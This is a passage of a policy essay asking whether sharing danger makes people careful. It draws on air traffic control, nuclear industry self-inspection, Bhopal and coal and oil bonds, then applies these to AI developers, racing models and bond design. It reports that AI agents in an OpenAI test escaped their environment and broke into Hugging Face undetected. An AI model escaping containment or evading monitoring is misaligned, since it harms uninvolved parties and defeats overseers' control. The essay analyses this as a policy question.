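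This spacing usually gives controllers time to correct a mistake. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately built in this slack. The designers divided the sky into sectors that barely affect one another, limited how aircraft can pass between them, and reserved different airspace for different kinds of flying. Other researchers, who studied American controllers as an example of a "high reliability organisation", credit their expertise, the priority they give to safety and their willingness to learn from errors. Both explanations could easily be right, since slack only helps if controllers notice their mistakes. Neither explanation requires the controllers to be in danger.

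Training and reporting help air traffic controllers notice mistakes. In the United States, trainees study at an academy and then handle real traffic beside an instructor who can take over at any moment. They qualify for one position at a time, which often takes years. Pilots repeat instructions back so the controller can catch a misheard altitude. Computers flag aircraft that come too close to each other, and since 2008 controllers have been able to report most of their honest mistakes without punishment, so they have much less reason to hide them.

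Air traffic control is only a partial example of safety without shared fate, because the pilots are on board. They can refuse an instruction they think is dangerous, and airliners carry a device that warns of a collision even if the controller has missed it. But neither safeguard is reliable when there is little room for error. In January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with an airliner landing in Washington, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The approved helicopter route could leave only about 75 feet vertically between a helicopter and an airliner landing on that runway. The Federal Aviation Administration already had records of thousands of close encounters near the airport but had not moved the route, and the people who drew it did not share the crews' danger.

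### Nuclear companies as hostages

Nobody died when the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, but the accident hurt every company that owned a reactor in the United States. The government paused the licensing of new plants and demanded expensive changes at existing ones, and the public became more hostile to the whole industry. Joseph Rees called his book on the industry's recovery *Hostages of Each Other* because a careless company could put a careful one hundreds of miles away out of business.

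The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that same year to inspect one another. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says they did so because they recognised that any one company's actions affected them all. Devanney, a blogger who thinks INPO is far more effective than the government regulator, adds that the Price-Anderson liability law had already made the companies each other's insurers. Some people now propose this arrangement for AI companies.

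Nuclear companies needed an institute and not just a warning because a company that causes an accident bears only part of the industry's loss. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had 27 members in 2007. If an accident anywhere cost each of them the same amount, the company that caused it would bear only a twenty-seventh of the industry's loss (s of about 0.04), which is a weak reason to take care. The 27 together would bear all of it, so they would gain by hiring inspectors to make each member as careful as the whole group would like. In reality, the company that has the accident also loses its reactor, so its own incentive is stronger than this.

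INPO inspects each plant about every two years. A team of 15 to 20 people, including experienced operators from rival companies, watches the plant operate and tests the control-room crew on a simulator. It checks maintenance, engineering, training and safety culture against standards that often go beyond what the law requires. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced) and privately tells the company's chief executive the rating. On later visits, it checks whether the plant has fixed its problems.

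If a company doesn't respond, INPO's head takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO said in 2007 that it had never had to do this, but a suspended company would struggle to get insurance. Members have authorised INPO to show its inspection reports to their collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which looks for anything that might make a plant uninsurable.

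INPO's board consists mostly of chief executives of the companies it inspects. They may have reason to go easy on each other, but each also has a lot to lose if another company runs a bad plant. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, even though they worked beside the reactor and were in danger themselves. INPO then told the owner's board that top management was to blame, and the company's president resigned.

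The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill later called on chief executives in the oil industry to put the same kind of pressure on their peers.

### Did INPO make nuclear plants safer?

American nuclear plants have improved a great deal since INPO began. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most went a year without an automatic shutdown. Workers' collective radiation dose and their accident rate had fallen by a factor of seven. In 2026 the NRC reported no reactors in the three worst of its five performance categories.

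INPO itself supplied the comparison between the 1980s and 2007. High output is mainly evidence of reliability. A plant that rarely shuts down unexpectedly is probably safer, because each emergency shutdown tests the equipment and the crew, but a company could also raise output by running a plant it should have shut down.

INPO's contribution is also hard to separate from other changes after 1979. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* says the accident led to more regulation and stricter enforcement, and argues that any robust safety culture began with the protesters who had learned enough engineering to challenge individual plants. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry association NEI, credits several causes, including the companies, the regulator and INPO. No group of American reactors stayed outside INPO, so there is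 no comparison group.

A more serious objection is that INPO works in secret. Members must keep its reports confidential and avoid involving its documents in lawsuits. INPO encourages plants to let the NRC read the reports on site, and it must make sure the NRC learns of any fault that the law requires a company to report. But people living near a plant, who would suffer most from an accident, usually can't find out its rating. Ratings do sometimes become public. An article by the IBEW, a union, celebrated Arkansas Nuclear One's rise to a rating of 1 and revealed that two years earlier the plant had reportedly received a 3, near the bottom of the range INPO was using.

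Secrecy probably makes the inspections more honest, since engineers would say less if they expected a lawyer to quote them. It also suits an industry that fears bad publicity as much as accidents. Because the companies' fate depends on what the public finds out, they have reason both to fix weak plants and to hide them.

Secret inspections can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the high-pressure cooling water. The leak had gone on for years despite INPO's regular visits and NRC oversight. INPO blamed a weak safety culture at the plant and told every American plant to teach its managers about the case and investigate any unexplained abnormal reading.

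The hostage relationship also depends on companies knowing each other. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive said that INPO had communicated little with some of the new companies designing reactors, especially very small ones. Many want to protect their designs from competitors, so INPO is drawing up confidentiality agreements that would let them talk. An accident at one of these companies could still hurt all the established ones.

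### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The mixture heated up and burst out as gas, which drifted over the crowded neighbourhoods beside the plant. The state government eventually confirmed 3,787 deaths, and other estimates are several times higher. The gas injured more than half a million people.

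The plant belonged to an Indian company that was just over half owned by Union Carbide, an American corporation based in Connecticut. The plant was losing money, and its managers had been cutting costs for years. They had reduced the number of workers on each shift and, months before the leak, turned off the refrigeration that kept the tank cool. A tower meant to burn off escaping gas was out of service, waiting for a new piece of pipe. Union Carbide has always maintained that a disgruntled worker put the water in deliberately. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why the equipment that should have limited the damage wasn't working.

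The workers were exposed to the danger, and some had protested about it after a gas leak killed one of their colleagues in 1981. An American team from Union Carbide had inspected the plant in 1982 and warned that a serious release was possible. A local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, also published several warnings. But none of these people could make the managers spend money. Unlike INPO's inspectors, the Americans worked for the owner, and no insurer or rival company was checking whether the plant followed their advice.

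Before the Bhopal disaster, the danger to the plant's neighbours put little pressure on Union Carbide, because they were mostly poor and had no say in how the plant operated. By contrast, a patient with brain damage in Massachusetts could sue, and the payout raised the insurance premiums of every anaesthetist in the state. After Three Mile Island, frightened Americans could lobby and vote against other companies' reactors. Union Carbide settled the Bhopal claims in 1989 for $470 million, which was less than $1,000 for each person killed or injured.

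Union Carbide had accidents in the United States as well as at Bhopal. In August 1985 a different toxic chemical escaped from its plant at Institute, West Virginia, and sent about 135 people to hospital, although nobody died. The two accidents damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, so each company's reputation now depended on the safety of the others. The companies responded with a joint safety programme called Responsible Care, but for years it had no independent inspectors and no real penalties for members that fell short.

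In 1986, the US Congress passed a law requiring companies to tell local officials and the public which hazardous chemicals they store. The people of Bhopal had lacked this information. Most of those who woke up choking didn't know what the gas was, and nobody had told them that breathing through a wet cloth might help.

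## Do AI developers share the danger they create?

Union Carbide's executives in Connecticut were nowhere near the gas leak at Bhopal. Most of the harm done by frontier AI systems also falls on people other than their developers, but many of those developers fear that AI could one day kill everyone, including them.

| Harm | Who bears most of it | What the developers bear |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot makes a user's mental crisis worse | The user and their family | Bad publicity, perhaps a lawsuit |
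| Criminals use AI for fraud | The people they cheat | Almost nothing |
| AI carries out or assists a cyberattack | The company or public service it hits | Lawsuits, if anyone can trace it |
| AI replaces workers | The workers | Little, and they sell the replacement |
| Someone uses AI to make a new disease or shut down a power grid | The public | Some of the same danger, though rich people can protect themselves better |
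| A few people use AI to control everyone else | Everyone else | Possibly a gain |
| AI causes human extinction | Everyone alive, and everyone who would have lived later | Their own lives |

AI developers share almost none of the everyday harms their systems cause. If a few people seized power, the developers could even gain, as a Victorian shipowner did when an over-insured ship sank.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Hugging Face had no part in the test but had to deal with the break-in, which normally means finding out what the intruders reached, closing the way in and reassuring customers. OpenAI's engineers were in no danger and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), did not detect what the agents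 were doing.

The consequences for OpenAI came later. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some evaluations while it added monitoring and other safeguards. The company also got a lot of bad publicity, and in November California sued it over the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). These consequences may well make OpenAI more careful, but they are financial and legal, and they depend on somebody tracing the attack to OpenAI.

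### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and explained why on X. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and helps to build its own successors. He also wrote that the developers themselves sincerely think AI "could kill us all" before 2030. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't really absorbed what was at stake, whereas Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

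Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research leader, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

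Neither company immediately answered reporters. Anthropic then said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when the company should slow down. It also said it wanted a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to pace the release of powerful models. Hubinger himself stressed that the risk from current models was low.

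Days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that racing towards self-improving AI was risky. He favoured a voluntary slowdown and binding rules for every company. But Nolan also reports that on 28 August OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

Critics suspected that the warnings were marketing, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful. That is hard to believe of Coxon, who left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although he still had shares in OpenAI. But if the warnings are sincere, they are a problem for the claim that shared fate makes people careful, because the companies are still building something that these people think may kill them.

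### Sharing a danger with eight billion people

AI developers are fully exposed to extinction, because nobody would escape it, but their borne share (s) is tiny. An executive who dies along with eight billion other people bears one eight-billionth of the deaths. An airline captain also bears a small share of the deaths in a crash, but loses almost nothing by diverting a flight, while an AI executive may lose a lot by delaying a product.

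Suppose that a delay would cost a company $10 billion and lower the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. If a life is worth $10 million, a figure commonly used in the United States, the delay is worth $800 billion to the world's eight billion people, or 80 times what it costs. An executive who owns 2% of the company would lose $200 million. Even if this executive values their own life at $10 billion, the extra safety is worth only $100,000 to them. So an executive who cared only about their own life and money would refuse the delay, even if they estimated the risk accurately.

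The answer changes if one decision removes a lot of risk. The same executive would give up $200 million for a delay that cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, because that reduction would be worth $1 billion to them. Self-protection could therefore stop someone from taking one large risk but not thousands of small ones, and building AI is mostly a long series of small decisions. Real executives also care about their children and about strangers, which should make them more careful than this hypothetical one.

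### Do the builders think the risk is small?

Stockton Rush dived in the Titan submersible because he thought it was safe, and some AI developers may be making the same mistake. Expert estimates of the risk vary widely. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20%, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. Machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 typically put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. Others put the risk at practically zero because they don't think the field is heading for superintelligence, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI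 labs are gambling with our lives*.

People who think the risk is close to zero have an obvious reason to carry on, but this can't explain why Hubinger still works at Anthropic. Nor does it fit Marks's remark that senior staff, who have the most influence, are also the most afraid. In many industries, by contrast, leaders are the ones who underestimate the danger. Marks was only giving his impression of his colleagues, but Coxon also said that executives express more fear in private than in the press.

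Other professions have refused much smaller risks. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a global ban on superintelligence, gives two examples. NASA requires that a crewed launch have at most a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew, who are volunteers. During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the atomic bomb project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. Hubinger's 10% is 27 times NASA's limit and more than 30,000 times Compton's.

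The comparison isn't quite fair, because Compton's colleagues could calculate the answer from known physics, while Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment about something that has never happened. Axios suggests that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Some developers may therefore state a high number without feeling the fear they would feel at a 10% chance of a plane crash. But great uncertainty about whether a machine will kill everyone is still a reason for concern.

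### Would the gains justify the risk?

Nolan reports that Anthropic was aiming for a stock market value of nearly $2 trillion and OpenAI for more than $1 trillion. Marks named commercial pressure as one reason companies keep building. The developers stand to become extremely rich if AI goes well, so perhaps they accept the danger for the money.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, worked out how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. He supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by g = 10% and carries a probability δ of ending the world. To weigh one against the other he uses v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

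δ·v < g

If δ is 1%, the danger is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption and the growth is worth 10%, so society should go ahead. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. Society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ.

| γ | Years of AI growth | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
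|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (extra consumption loses value slowly) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With γ = 1, society should accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With γ = 2, it should stop after less than five years. If δ is 2%, the danger is equivalent to a 12% loss from the start, so society should not use the AI at all with either value of γ. Jones says his risk figures are "completely made up", so the table shows how much the answer depends on unknown numbers, not how much risk is acceptable.

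The same formula implies that rich people should be the most cautious. Even with γ = 1, v reaches 10 for someone who consumes 55 times the American average, or about $2.2 million a year, and that person should refuse even one year of the gamble. Many AI executives could easily spend that much. Money is therefore a poor reason for them to take the whole gamble knowingly, but it could still motivate a series of small steps that each add little risk.

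In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) found that in most of the cases he considered, spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce the risk would be worthwhile, even if the welfare of future generations were ignored. In the United States that is about $300 billion a year. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated staffing at the AI companies and thought that everyone working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

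### Risking death for a longer life

Jones found that people with a high γ, though otherwise cautious, might accept a large risk of dying from AI if it also cures diseases. They would do so to reduce their risk of dying from something else, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make extinction from AI a serious topic, took this argument further. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. Safe superintelligence, he supposes, would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x,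 it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x)·1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then asks whether to wait while researchers make AI safer. On his figures, about 1 person in 40 dies each year. If the risk of catastrophe is now 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by about two percentage points. When he accounts for people's preference for the near future and their dislike of gambles, the best delays get longer, but they are still often no more than a few years. In many cases he prefers to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, since researchers can learn most from studying the real system. He warns that a badly designed pause could do harm, for example by moving the work to less scrupulous developers.

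Bostrom's calculation counts only the welfare of people who are already alive. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in his reply, *Full speed ahead!*, that extinction would also prevent all future generations. He adds that most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life that came with even a 1% chance of AI killing everyone in 2030. His main complaint is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

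Jan Kulveit made a related objection in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. He pointed out that ordinary people want things that life expectancy doesn't measure, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom answered that he was working out what one moral view implies and would not claim that it is correct. That is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but it means the 97% figure is no guide to how much risk a company may impose on other people.

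It is unclear how many developers think this way. At least some know the argument, since Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (2026). Bostrom observes that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want superintelligence soon, and that those who take part in a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory".

If some developers do prefer the gamble, shared fate won't protect people who don't. Passengers rely on the pilot wanting to get home alive. A pilot who would accept a 10% chance of crashing in return for a thousand-year life faces the same danger as the passengers but would take a risk they might refuse.

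### The race

According to Coxon, Anthropic's theory is that no rival will act as responsibly, so the world is safer if Anthropic gets there first. The Next Web calls the situation a trap in which everyone seems to believe the risk is real but nobody believes they can stop alone.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed how such a trap could work even when a disaster hurts every competitor equally. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, z, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus z, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability z. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and every team gets 0.

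If the AI works, the winning team gets a payoff of 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how much a team hates to lose. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows how capable it is. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff. The extra danger subtracts only 0.005, because a team's own precautions matter only if it wins, which happens half the time. Both teams therefore have a reason to keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5, where the gain from a further cut no longer exceeds the loss. At that point the chance of disaster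 is 50%, and each team's expected payoff has fallen to 0.25.

In general, the teams settle on z = µ/(e·n), or on complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. With µ = 1, the chances of disaster are:

| Enmity (e) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

The race is more dangerous when teams can see each other's ability. For the two teams with e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. AI companies advertise their models' test scores, so they know a good deal about each other.

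An enmity (e) of 1 is hard to believe when the disaster is extinction, because it means that a team would as soon die as see a rival succeed. People who fear for their lives should have a low e. With five teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.1, the model gives complete safety. But if the teams are so closely matched that a little carelessness decides the race, say with µ = 0.1, the same enmity gives an 80% chance of disaster. Shared fate helps in this model by lowering enmity, but a close enough race cancels the benefit.

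The model also casts some doubt on the idea that one company's restraint achieves nothing. With five teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, a team that drops out reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 50%, because the others feel less pressure. Its own expected payoff rises slightly, from 0.24 to 0.25. In practice, rivals might hire its staff and take over its customers. If the company that dropped out was the most careful, the risk could go up. The model can't represent that, because all its teams choose the same level of safety. Anthropic may be right that it is more careful than its rivals, but every company in a race has a reason to believe this about itself.

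*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which competitors race ahead however large the disaster would be. This could happen, for example, if the danger is the same whoever wins. Each company would then face the disaster whether it came first or second, so the size of the disaster would give it no reason to hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by contrast, argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than racers think and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium.

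Companies could also make losing less painful. The proposed Windfall Clause would have them promise to donate a large part of any enormous profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the race model. Suppose that the two teams with e = 1 each pledge half the prize, and that each values a donated dollar at 60 cents. Their effective enmity falls to 0.625, and the chance of disaster drops from 50% to 20%. With five teams it drops only from 80% to 68%. The winner also has to keep the promise, at a time when it may be powerful enough to ignore a court.

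### Who can stop the work?

A foreman at Upper Big Branch could stop his section from cutting coal for an hour, though he risked suspension. A researcher at an AI company can refuse a task or resign, as Coxon did, but the company can keep training its models without that researcher. Coxon urged other researchers to use the moment "to call for different conditions".

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By September it had more than 1,300 signatures, including those of senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, as Nolan reports. The race model may explain why they wrote to a government and not just to their own managers. A company that slows down alone may lose, but if both teams in the two-team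 example had to choose complete safety, each could expect a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.25. Like the miners' safety committees, the signatories wanted a power that none of them had individually, though the letter itself didn't give it to them.

Executives can stop work, and both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after the break-ins of the summer. But the companies mostly wrote their own rules for stopping and can change them. The Next Web reports that in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a commitment in its responsible scaling policy to act even if its rivals did not. A government has more power over them, and in June the White House used its national security authority to force two Anthropic models offline worldwide.

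On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and the board's safety committee. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". He is exposed to that danger himself, and he has formal authority as a member of a board that can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. But when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had accused him of a lack of candour, so the dispute wasn't clearly about safety. Still, many of those employees had a financial stake in the company, and a board that tried to halt a profitable model might meet the same resistance.

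Outside evaluators have recently begun to work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations, which publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These evaluators would die in the same catastrophe as the developers but have much less to gain from the companies' success, so they may judge the risk more soberly. If they found a training run dangerous, they could report it, but the company's managers would still decide whether to stop it.

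## Could bonds put AI developers' own money at risk?

The evaluators now working inside AI companies can report a dangerous training run, but the report alone costs the company nothing. A bond could make such a report cost the company money. However, people use "bond" for two arrangements with opposite effects.

A company posts a financial assurance bond in advance, as money or a guarantee, and loses it if the company causes harm or fails to meet an obligation. This raises the company's borne share (s), because part of the loss falls on the company even if it has nothing else left to pay with. Investors in a catastrophe bond earn a high yield but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. This shifts the loss from the company to the investors, so by itself it would encourage carelessness. It makes a company careful only if investors charge safer companies less.

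### Clean-up bonds

Under a 1977 US law, a coal company can't open a mine until a state or federal regulator has approved its plan for restoring the land. The regulator estimates what the restoration would cost, and the company must post a bond for that amount. GAO, Congress's audit agency, describes the later steps in *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018). Most of the regulators it interviewed review the amount at least every two and a half years. To get the bond back, the company must restore the land and show that new vegetation has survived for five years, or ten in dry regions. If the company doesn't do the work, the regulator takes the money and restores the land itself.

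Few mining companies put up cash to cover the cleanup of their mines. In 2017, surety bonds made up 76% of the $10.2 billion in financial assurance that regulators held. The mining company pays a surety company to guarantee the cleanup, and the surety must pay if the mining company doesn't do it. The surety therefore has a reason to examine a company closely before signing.

Between July 2007 and June 2016, companies forfeited more than 450 of these bonds. The money covered the clean-up in 52% of cases and fell short in 22%. Regulators didn't yet know whether it would be enough in the rest. Some bonds fell short because the company had mined differently from its plan, and others because the mine caused water pollution that nobody had predicted.

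Oil-well bonds have covered much less of the cleanup cost, because regulators relied on flat minimums. From 1960 to 2024, a $10,000 bond could cover all of an operator's wells on one federal lease. Plugging a single well and restoring its site costs $71,000 on average, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026). Officials could have required more, but they set 82% of the bonds at the minimum. The government raised the minimum to $150,000 in 2024, and in June 2026 it proposed returning it to $10,000.

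### The Texas drilling bond

Even small bonds can change an industry. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a 2001 law that made all Texas oil and gas operators guarantee their clean-up costs. Many small operators had been judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay all the damages they might owe, so the part they couldn't pay didn't deter them. They could run a well until it stopped making money, then go bankrupt and leave the state to plug the "orphan" well.

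Each operator had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so operators couldn't choose to delay. In any month of that year, Boomhower could therefore compare operators that already had a bond with similar ones that didn't need one yet, while both faced the same oil price.

About 15% of operators left the industry that year, compared with 9% the year before, according to Boomhower's online appendix. In the smallest fifth, the share rose from 17% to 28%. In the largest fifth it stayed at 7%. Other outcomes changed too:

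| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Oil and gas output of the smallest 80% of operators | 5% lower |
| Orphan wells per lease, among operators that closed | 65% lower |
| Violations of water-protection rules | 25% lower |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | 69% lower |

The last three figures compare Texas before and after the law, so something else might have caused the change. Boomhower checked the other oil and gas rules that Texas changed at the time and found them mostly procedural. Using Louisiana as a comparison reduced his estimate of the fall in blowouts to 51%, with a plausible range of 5% to 97%. If the fall is real, it matters for shared fate because a blowout endangers the rig's crew first, and the crews were just as exposed before the law as after it.

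Part of the improvement came from a change in operators. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that sureties and insurers based their prices on an operator's finances and safety record, and that many of the worst operators closed. Larger companies with better records took over most of the production.

The bonds were small. An operator with up to ten wells needed a $25,000 bond, or as little as $2,500 a well, according to McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*. But operators in the smallest fifth took in less than about $27,000 a year, so for them the bond was very large. Some may have closed for reasons unrelated to their safety. In 2003, the Texas House Research Organization recorded complaints that many small producers couldn't get bonds at a reasonable price after the attacks of September 2001.

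The law didn't end the problem. The bill for Texas's orphan wells reached a record $202 million in 2026, according to *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* (Cowan, 2026). A company can also escape the cost of plugging an old well by selling it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) finds that wells in four states change hands about every 13 years. Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than those that had not been sold, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Some of these sales make sense, because a small firm can often run an old well more cheaply. Still, Armitage said on Resources Radio's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans* that companies should post adequate bonds from the start of a well's life.

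### When the bond is only a promise

The 1977 coal law also lets states accept self-bonds, in which a company guarantees the clean-up with its own finances. A company can qualify with a good credit rating, a net worth of at least $10 million, or at least $20 million in fixed assets, if it meets other conditions. It can promise up to a quarter of its net worth, but state regulators often didn't know how much a company had already promised in other states.

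Between August 2015 and April 2016, the three largest American coal companies, Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources, filed for bankruptcy. They had promised $2.3 billion of clean-up through self-bonds, according to the Western Organization of Resource Councils' *Now is the time to end self bonding*.

In 2015 Wyoming's regulator ordered one company to replace a $411 million self-bond because the company no longer qualified. The company went bankrupt without doing so. The regulator could have stopped the mining but let it continue without a valid bond, because otherwise the company would have had no income to pay for restoring the land. The company replaced the self-bond about 17 months after the order, as part of its bankruptcy settlement. By October 2017 all three companies had replaced their self-bonds or were due to, so the public seems not to have had to pay for the restoration.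 But if the companies had shut down for good, the states might have recovered very little. GAO recommended that Congress consider ending self-bonding.

An AI company worth a trillion dollars would pass any such test of its finances. But much of that value is a guess about future profits, and a disaster bad enough to make the company forfeit the bond could destroy most of its value within days. A self-bond would therefore add almost nothing to what the company already stood to lose.

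### What an AI bond would need

A bond for AI developers would need an amount, an event that forfeits it, somebody to judge whether the event has happened, and a date when the company gets its money back.

The size of a bond is hard to set, because a regulator can estimate the cost of filling a pit but not the cost of an AI catastrophe. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model law, counts harm as catastrophic if it causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A LessWrong post, *Foom Liability*, suggests that the most ambitious AI companies should carry $10 billion to $100 billion in insurance.

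The earlier model of care shows roughly how much the size of the bond matters. Suppose that an accident would do $100 billion of harm and that the company would lose only its bond. The best amount for society would be $69 million spent on care, which would reduce the chance of an accident to 0.01%. With a $1 billion bond, the company spends $23 million and the chance is 1%, a hundred times higher. With a bond of $100 million or less, it spends nothing.

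A bond also gives a company no financial reason to take a precaution that costs more than the bond. If delaying a product would cost a company $10 billion, even the certainty of losing a $10 billion bond by releasing it on time would only make the company indifferent between the two. Executives would bear only a small part of the loss themselves, because most of the money belongs to other shareholders.

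A large cash deposit is expensive even for a careful company. If the company could earn 10 percentage points more a year by investing the money in its own business, a $10 billion deposit would cost it $1 billion a year. Companies would want a surety to guarantee the amount instead, and the surety would have to judge how dangerous each company was.

What triggers forfeiture of a bond matters as much as its size. A bond tied to catastrophic harm would be forfeited only after the harm, and a court might need years to decide whose model had caused it. A regulator could instead tie the bond to duties, such as running a required test before release or keeping AI agents inside their test environment. OpenAI's agents probably did far less than $1 billion of damage when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have lost a bond tied to containment but not one tied to catastrophe. But a company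 might hide such escapes to keep its money, as Massey hid hazards in a second set of books. It would be better to take the bond for concealing or ignoring an incident than for having one.

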